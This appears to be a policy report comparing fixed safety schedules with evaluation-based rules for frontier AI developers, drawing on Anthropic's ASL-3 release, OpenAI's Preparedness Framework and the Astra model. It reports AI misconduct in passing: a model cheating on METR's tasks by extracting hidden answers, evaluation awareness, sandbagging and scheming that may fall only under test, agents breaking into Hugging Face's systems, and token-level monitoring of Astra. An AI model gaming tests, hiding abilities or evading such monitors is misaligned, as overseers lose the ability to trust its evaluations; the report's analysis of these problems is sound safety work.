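# Fixed safety requirements for frontier AI developers that cannot reliably estimate their own models' risk

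## Two ways to set a safety requirement

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. People could use these models to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, so governments and the companies themselves have written rules on how a developer must protect a model and limit its use. Most of these rules make the required protections depend on tests that the developer runs on its own model. A regulator could instead set the protections in advance and tie them to a fact that outsiders can check, such as the amount of computing used in training.

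Suppose a company has rented a large cluster of chips, followed published methods, and trained a model on about the same scale as the leading ones. It employs good engineers, but no virologists, no one who has broken into networks professionally, and no one who has designed a test for dangerous abilities. It wants to start selling access to the model next month. What should a regulator require of it?

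A regulator that waited for evidence of danger would require nothing of this company, because nobody is looking for that evidence. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, would instead require the developer to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. This company can't show that, so it would have to stop. A regulator who finds both outcomes unattractive could give the company a list of protections and let it proceed once they are in place. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far the list can substitute for the missing evidence.

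### From a test to a safeguard

A safeguard, in what follows, is any measure that lowers risk. Security for the model's weights is one (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it). Filters on use and limits on release are others. An evaluation-based requirement is a requirement whose strictness depends on what tests of the particular model show. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. Its main example concerns weapons, and it runs like this:

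1. Someone chooses a threshold. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
2. The developer runs a capability evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do.
3. The developer compares the results with the threshold and arrives at a finding: the model is past it, close to it, or well short of it.
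4. The finding settles the safeguards. If the model is past the threshold, the developer may offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found most of these components in most of them. Nine policies contain capability thresholds, and nine contain conditions for halting a planned deployment.

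A regulator can do step 1 before the model exists. Steps 2 and 3 need information about the specific model, which is hard to get. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompting, further training or better tools. The tester therefore has to put substantial work into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that this takes experienced researchers with time and resources, which the company in the example lacks.

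For that company the chain fails at step 2, and the bare if-then form has no provision for that failure. A developer that never finds capability X never has to implement safeguards Y, so one that tests poorly is treated the same as one that searched hard and found nothing. A rule can partly fix this by requiring tests, but that doesn't make a developer able to test well.

### From a trigger to a safeguard

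A fixed schedule lists the safeguards a developer must provide at each level of an observable trigger, such as training compute or spending. A regulator or standards body draws it up in advance. A simple schedule might require ordinary commercial security below a certain amount of training compute. Above that amount, it might require security that would stop a professional criminal group, filters against requests for help with weapons, and a promise not to publish the weights.

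To use a fixed requirement, the company looks up how much computing it used to train its model, finds the line for that amount, and puts the listed safeguards in place. The company needs only that figure, not information about what the model can do. An engineer can read the figure off the training records, and a regulator can compare it with the cloud provider's bills.

Laboratories that handle germs already work from a list of this kind. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the US biosafety levels, each of which comes with specific containment measures, down to where the handwashing sinks go. The paper also notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, modelled its AI Safety Levels on them. In Anthropic's version, though, a model's capability determined its level. The two designs can therefore use identical safeguards at each level and differ only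 in what determines a model's level.

Another advantage of a trigger is timing. Schuett and colleagues observe that developers need to know whether a rule covers them before the duty falls due, and that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. They argue that it therefore makes little sense to limit a duty that applies before training to models "with certain capabilities." Developers do know how much compute they plan to use before training starts. This matters because the weights could be stolen during training, and a duty that starts only after the final tests would come too late to prevent that.

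A fixed schedule still requires judgement. Its drafter has to decide, for a whole class of models that mostly don't exist yet, how dangerous they are likely to be and which safeguards would help. Schuett and colleagues think regulators of frontier AI are badly placed to do this at present, because nobody is sure which behaviour would reduce the risk and developers know more than the regulator. For now they prefer high-level principles under close oversight, with more specific rules added over time. This is a serious objection to a fixed schedule, but it has less force in the case of the company in the example, which doesn't know what adequate behaviour would be either.

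"Schedule" here means a list of requirements. Some rules also contain a timetable of tests, for example before deployment, during training and at intervals after release. METR treats the timing and frequency of evaluations as a separate element of company policies and finds it in nine of the twelve. A requirement with a rigid timetable is still evaluation-based, because the safeguards depend on the test results. A fixed schedule may include a duty to let outside testers in, provided that none of its other requirements depend on what they find.

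### A capability evaluation is not a risk estimate

So far "what tests show" and "how risky the model is" have sat close together, and they need pulling apart. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 questions about rescuing failed experiments in a virology laboratory, and the model gets 80 right. That is the result of a capability evaluation. A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, for a particular model in a particular use. Getting from the 80 to a risk estimate takes a good deal more, as a formula shows that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, quote from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues:

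P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". In an example with invented numbers, a developer concludes from the test results and whatever else it knows that there is a 60% chance the model could really guide a novice. It estimates a 5% chance that someone gets past the filters and uses the model this way within a year, and a 2% chance that such an attempt causes an outbreak. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700 a year. If the developer then publishes the weights, anybody can strip out the filters, and the chance of misuse rises to 50%. The estimated risk becomes ten times larger, about 1 in 170 a year, although the model still gets 80 questions right. To finish the estimate, the developer would also have to say how many people the outbreak would harm.

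Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, similarly concludes that capability tests are most useful for showing whether a capability exists and are poor at showing how likely or how consequential its use would be. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation for frontier AI, finds no reliable method for making probabilistic claims about most of the risks, especially large future harms, and advises regulators to design safety specifications with that difficulty in mind.

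Evaluation-based requirements, at least in the form the companies have adopted, therefore rely on the first factor in the formula rather than on risk estimates. Whoever wrote the threshold has already made an assumption about the other two factors, usually without giving numbers. The two designs are more alike than they look, since neither uses a risk estimate. Schuett and colleagues point out that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. A fixed schedule with a compute trigger is thus two steps removed from risk, while a test-based rule is one step removed if the test is good. For this reason, laws with compute thresholds have tended to use them as a first filter to pick out the developers who must then assess their models.

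### Three ways of lacking an estimate

A developer can come up short on that first factor for quite different reasons, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The company may have run no tests, like the one in the example. It lacks staff, money or will, and a regulator can address these by ordering tests, sending in outside testers, or giving the company time to hire. Cheap preliminary tests might also help. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy, starts with them. But METR wrote it for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, where a low score on an easy test is believable. A model on the scale of the leaders would probably do well on the easy tests, so the company could not use them to show that its risk is low.

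A developer's tests may be unable to rule out a danger. Most tests set the model an easier task than the one that worries people, because nobody can run an experiment that asks novices to build a weapon. If the model fails the easier task, the developer has reasonable grounds for thinking it would fail the harder one. If it succeeds, the developer loses that evidence of safety but still doesn't know whether the model could do the harder task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a threshold. Repeating the same tests would not have helped them. A developer in this position can run a slower and more realistic study, such as one in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, or it can apply the safeguards as though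 the model had crossed the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a similar buffer, with safeguards applied when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has clearly demonstrated it.

The most awkward case is a clear result that nobody should trust. The model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently (evaluation awareness), or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The tester may have elicited the model's capabilities poorly. The developer may have gamed the test or left bad results out of its report; participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues worried about both. A test can also overstate a model's danger if the model saw similar questions in training and answers from memory. More tests by the same method would have the same fault. A check of the test itself by someone other than the developer would help, as would a willingness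 to discard the result. This case is harder for a regulator to spot than the other two, because a missing test leaves a gap and an inconclusive one is usually reported as such, while a bad test can come with a confident finding that the model is safe.

A fixed schedule could serve as a fallback in all three cases, applying when a firm's own estimate is missing or fails its checks. Bank regulators use a similar arrangement, in which a bank follows a fixed formula unless it has permission to use its own model. The fallback would clearly apply to a developer that ran no tests. It would apply to a developer with an untrustworthy result only if somebody checked that result. Inconclusive tests are a less clear case, and a drafter would have to specify whether "we cannot rule it out" counts as an estimate. If it does, the developer may escape both the safeguards for dangerous models and the fallback.

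### Too strict and too lax

A schedule sorts models by something other than their danger, so it will set the wrong requirements for some of them. It is too strict when it puts a harmless model on a demanding line. The developer bears most of that cost through security spending and delayed sales, and its customers bear some through higher prices or products that are never released to them. The burden is probably heaviest on small firms, because a secure data centre doesn't get much cheaper when fewer people use the model. The schedule is too lax when it puts a dangerous model on an easy line, or when the line is right but its safeguards are too weak. The harm then falls on the people hurt by someone using the model. They had no part in the decision, and the developer compensates them only as far as the courts can make it.

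Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Schuett and colleagues note that a more cautious regime will cover more systems, to avoid missing dangerous ones, and a more permissive regime will cover fewer. A conservative schedule is one whose drafter has chosen to be too strict more often than too lax. Later pressure is likely to favor laxity, because developers know when a strict threshold burdens them and can complain, while the future victims of a lax one don't know who they are. A threshold can also become laxer over time, because better training methods get more capability out of the same compute, so one that was cautious when the regulator set it may not be a few years later. Developers can also deliberately train just below the threshold.

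Evaluation-based rules also lead to both errors, but one model at a time, when a test gives a misleading result, and a good tester can reduce them. An error in a schedule remains until someone rewrites the line that contains it.

If the schedule is only a fallback, making it somewhat too strict gives developers a reason to produce good evidence about their models, since those that choose not to investigate must meet the stricter requirements. This works if the company in the example can buy competent tests. If nobody can yet test its model well, the company has no way to get off the schedule, and the regulator has to defend the strict requirements as a permanent rule.

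## How well developers can estimate the risk of their own models

The company in the example could not test its model because it had never hired anyone who knew how. Expert testers have trouble too, and in June 2026 one of the most experienced got three incompatible results from a single test.

### One test, three answers

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks that take a skilled person from minutes to many hours. The test produces a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It isn't how long the model can keep running. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve usually slopes down as the tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which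 it crosses 50%.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts those runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

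The spread comes from how the runs in which the model cheats are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating runs are dropped. A rate of 30% means the curve has already fallen below 50% among shorter tasks. If the rate is 70%, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, where METR has no data and the curve is a guess. Dropping the cheating runs also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that best fix the crossing point. As a result, the upper limit was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

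None of the scorings is clearly correct. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. A regulator worried about hacking might also see breaking the test as a worrying ability. If a rule required stronger security above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold on METR's standard scoring and above it on the other two, so whoever chose the scoring method would also decide whether the model needed stronger security.

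Despite the failed measurement, METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own policy. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak support here, because one reason to test a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the exercise as formal oversight.

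### A trial with people in a laboratory

The risk from biological weapons depends partly on what a person could do with a model's help, which automated tests can't measure. The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

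Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, which was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These nine successes are weak evidence about whether AI helped, since one more in the AI group and one fewer in the other would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

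They therefore ran a further analysis after the fact, pooling all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions, that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62. That range runs from somewhat reducing people's chance of success to more than doubling it. Other results suggest some benefit, including that the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

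The interval is good evidence against large effects, such as the models of mid-2025 making novices ten times as likely to succeed at these tasks. But a regulator can't use it to determine whether the effect is zero or a doubling. Because the trial would probably have missed a doubling, "no significant difference" is a poor reason to drop a safeguard.

Even a precise multiplier would not settle a decision about safeguards, which also depends on how many attacks would succeed without AI and how much harm each would cause. Two regulators who accepted every number in the trial could reach opposite decisions if they assumed different death tolls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt a biological attack without AI, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That is an expected 0.01 successful attacks a year. If they all used AI and the trial's multiplier carried over,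 the figure would be 0.0074 at the low end of the interval, 0.0142 in the middle and 0.0262 at the high end. If a successful attack kills 100 people, the middle estimate adds less than one expected death a year, and costly safeguards look hard to justify. If it starts a pandemic that kills a million, the same estimate adds 4,200 expected deaths a year.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The novices had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it, so more practised users might have got more help. The trial also finished in August 2025 and appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Even this slow, realistic study therefore left the worst case uncertain.

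### When a model hides what it can do

The novices' trouble in getting good answers is an ordinary example of poor elicitation. Developers try harder to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several versions of the model saved during training, including some without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used the highest score that any version achieved. This is sensible, but the highest score observed is still only a lower limit on what the model can do. To rule out a danger, a developer has to argue that its own attempts were at least as good as those of a determined attacker, who may have months and better tools.

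Failure on a simplified task is more convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure on the full task. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber test that shows the model which piece of code contains the flaw. It suggests starting with cheap tests like this and moving to harder ones if the model passes.

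A model might also be sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, reproduces Anthropic's account of how it checked for this. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help. Researchers then read the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6* also quotes Anthropic's concession that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by a check like this.

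To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them, and there is growing evidence that models do. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report a comparison of two versions of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. However, Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer that counted only unprompted remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised evaluations less often.

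Looking inside the model reveals more cases of test recognition. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, on 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations with users.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it does comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. They trained models to stop scheming, meaning covertly working against their instructions. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again. Some of the improvement may therefore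 have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the effect as a difference:

ED = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate of the same behaviour in ordinary use

In their illustration, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety limit is 10%. If other evidence indicates that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in ordinary use, then it schemes in 25% of ordinary use and exceeds the limit despite passing the test. Running the test more often doesn't solve this problem. Mixing test-like and ordinary settings and reporting only the average doesn't solve it either, because a model that misbehaves half the time in both settings can have the same average as one that always misbehaves in one and never in the other. A tester has to compare the two settings directly, which requires a test that the model mistakes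 for ordinary use.

If testers could detect each case in which a model silently recognises a test, they could discard the affected runs. To try this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping the subject out of its written reasoning, so that they knew which cases to look for. They then applied three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity. None found those cases reliably, even though the clues that gave the tests away were conspicuous. They studied one mid-sized model with an artificial habit, so other models may be easier or harder to read.

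Researchers disagree about how much all this distorts results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download). The distortion is probably a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do, since a model that demonstrates an ability in a test has it. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a formal view on whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

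### Which developers fall short, and why

Everything so far concerns developers and testers near the top of the field. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, compared a wider group in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

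These scores rate written policies, so a company may test its models well despite a thin policy, or ignore a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Developers that have published no policy get no score, so the ratings leave out the firms outsiders know least about, including any like the company in the example.

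Breaking the scores down by category helps separate lack of effort from limits that every company faces. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Most of that gap is lack of effort, since at least one competitor already follows each of the practices that the others lack. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, which requires no new science. On risk analysis and evaluation, a company that matched the best on every criterion would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. Even the best practices combined fall well short, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

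*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes problems that lack scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. It has a third category for AI practices that conflict with established risk management. The distinction between the first two matters to regulators because ordering a developer to test better can fix only a failure to do what others already know how to do.

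Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 shows what is left when a developer has made the effort. The company had set scores on AI research tasks below which it could easily conclude that a model was not dangerously good at such research. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the danger threshold, but it did so mainly from its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of employees. Those people know the model well, and their judgement is worth something. They also work for the company that wants to release it, and an outsider can't repeat the measurement. (How Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards as a precaution in such cases is a separate matter.)

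Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, think a regulator should weigh the burden of testing against the developer's size and capacity, but should also ask how far the developer's constraints result from its own choices. The company in the example chose to train a frontier-scale model without hiring testers, so it would have a weak case for leniency. Where no earlier risk estimate exists, they suggest relying on early indicators such as the volume of training data, the development methods and the likely number of users. These are similar to the triggers in a fixed schedule, but Mougan and colleagues would use them to choose a test, whereas the triggers in a schedule would determine which safeguards apply.

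### The case for estimating anyway

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same shortcomings. They argue that developers have mostly measured capabilities and haven't yet properly tried to estimate risk. They outline a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

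The method starts with scenarios that set out each step from the model to the harm, such as an attacker choosing a target, getting in and doing damage. The analyst then estimates a probability or quantity for each step, using test results and past incidents where they exist and structured questioning of experts where they don't. The analyst also has to allow for steps that depend on one another, since an attacker skilled enough to get in is probably better at causing damage too. Finally, a computer draws a value from the range for each step and combines the values, repeating this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible outcomes.

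In an invented cyber crime example, analysts think there will be 20 to 200 attempts a year, that 1% to 5% would succeed without AI, that AI multiplies the success rate by 1 to 3, and that each success costs $1 million to $10 million. Multiplying all the low values gives an annual loss of $200,000, while multiplying all the high values gives $300 million, 1,500 times as much. Most simulated outcomes would fall well inside that range, but they would still vary widely.

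In SaferAI's defence, I think the ignorance was there before the exercise, though a sceptic would say the exercise only expressed it in dollars.

Capability thresholds already rest on unstated assumptions about attackers and damage, and writing down numbers lets other people challenge those assumptions. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company that never states how much risk it accepts still accepts some through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders have trouble scrutinising that amount. The calculation also shows which estimates are most worth improving. Pinning down the cost of a successful attack would shrink the range from 1,500-fold to 150-fold, whereas pinning down the effect of AI would shrink it only to 500-fold.

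Expert judgement is the weak point of these risk estimates. A companion study to the laboratory trial asked specialists and practised forecasters to predict the trial's results. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Using those forecasts in a risk model would have meant assuming that AI more than doubled a novice's chances, when the trial found no sign of this on its main measure. This is only one case, and the error was on the cautious side. Touzet and colleagues call for calibrating experts by checking their judgement against questions with known answers, but few such questions exist for rare catastrophes.

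Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine fixed requirements with probabilistic estimates. They want the same for AI, though they expect firm guarantees to be difficult while nobody can fully explain how the models work.

Whether developers can estimate a risk depends on the type of risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at SaferAI, notes that SaferAI has already applied the method to cyber misuse, where analysts can use a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records about real attackers. For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably constrain or halt what an AI system does, Carlucci and colleagues find that the method fails at every stage. There is no agreed way to divide the scenario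 into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred to provide a base rate, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are too immature to supply the missing numbers. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask a developer for a modelled estimate of cyber misuse risk, but would need another basis for deciding what safeguards to require against loss of control.

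## Safeguards applied when tests could not rule out danger: Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection than its predecessors had, although it could not determine whether the model was dangerous enough to need it. OpenAI then made similar decisions about its own models, and in September 2026 it released one that had reached the top level of its safety policy. Both companies had if-then policies and kept testing, but when the results were unclear, they applied safeguards without waiting for a finding of danger, much as a fixed schedule would have required.

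### Claude Opus 4 and AI Safety Level 3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to protect against more capable attackers, but not governments.

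*TIME* reported that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the day of the model's release. The evidence did not establish that it could, and Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's policy requires the higher level of protection when a model reaches the capability threshold, and also when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. A simple if-then commitment would require it only in the first case. Anthropic describes its decision as erring on the side of caution, but the policy, as summarized here, may have required it.

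The clause covers more models as tests get less accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 80 out of 100, and the test has a margin of error of 10 points. A simple if-then rule applies the safeguards from 80 upwards, while a rule that applies them until the developer has ruled out the danger starts at 70. If the margin grows to 50 points, because models recognise the test or because the test is too unlike a real attack, the second rule starts at 30 and probably covers every large model the company makes. The score then hardly matters, and the company in effect has one list of safeguards for all its leading models.

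In 2025, Anthropic released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, according to the model's system card. Anthropic therefore still believed it could tell which models needed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had started early. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that later models might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the standard in place to prepare for those models. The standard specified what kind of attacker the protections had to stop, and Anthropic's staff then worked out the measures.

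Anthropic's measures on use aim to stop the model from guiding someone through an extended weapons project. They do not try to stop a user from learning a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. A particular aim is to block universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that consistently get past a model's refusals. Separate AI models, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, read requests and answers in real time and block a small class of harmful material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it trains new classifiers on imitations of any that are found.

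To protect the weights, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, for example, and only approved software can run on staff machines. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the weights are a very large file. If they took up a terabyte and a thief could send out only one megabyte per second without attracting attention, copying them would take more than eleven days. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.)

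If Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 protections, Anthropic used some extra computing unnecessarily, and its classifiers blocked some legitimate questions. The protections were a fallback that Anthropic said it might remove or adjust if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Applying ASL-3 as a precaution let Anthropic release Opus 4 without determining whether the model had passed the ASL-3 threshold. But it still had to use tests to rule out the need for ASL-4 before the release.

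### OpenAI's High and Critical labels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In the table below, misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's wishes.

| Area | A model is High if it | High requires | A model is Critical if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
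| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
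| AI self-improvement | helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | strong security | fully automates AI research |

The entry for High cyber is the longest because a model that can break into other people's systems might also get around the software that OpenAI uses to contain it. At the Critical level, the requirement is the same in all three areas, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

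Unlike Anthropic's policy, this framework has no automatic rule for an unclear result. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reads the test results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the framework, staff should also start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding.

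In practice OpenAI went further. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, as High capability in biology as a precaution. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI later called GPT-5.3-Codex "the first model we treated as High capability in cybersecurity", which is a weaker claim than saying the model had High capability.

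Between those two releases, OpenAI had turned the precaution into a planning assumption. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company was assuming its new models could reach "High" risk. This is close to a fixed schedule with one entry, which applies to every new OpenAI model.

The safeguards OpenAI requires are much less fixed than the trigger for applying them. OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards but says they are not a definitive checklist. Staff have to show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether they have. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls it better than the old one but objects that it generally doesn't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".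 An outside inspector could check whether Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, but would have to repeat much of OpenAI's analysis to check whether it has sufficiently minimised a risk.

### Astra reaches a tier with no safeguards written

The framework didn't even offer examples for the Critical level. In April 2025 OpenAI said that none of its models had reached that level and that it expected to update the framework before one did.

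OpenAI's earlier rule was stricter. Under the 2023 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards, in a document it writes itself.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It continued work on the model but introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and encrypted weights, and paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them.

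OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, during a cyber evaluation, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls it was building in the meantime.

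OpenAI's most elaborate safeguard was monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

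For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. These rules already form a small schedule. The trigger still depends on capability, but it is easier to establish that a model is at least as capable as Sol than that it can carry out a new kind of attack.

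OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It started releasing the model on 3 September. *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way.

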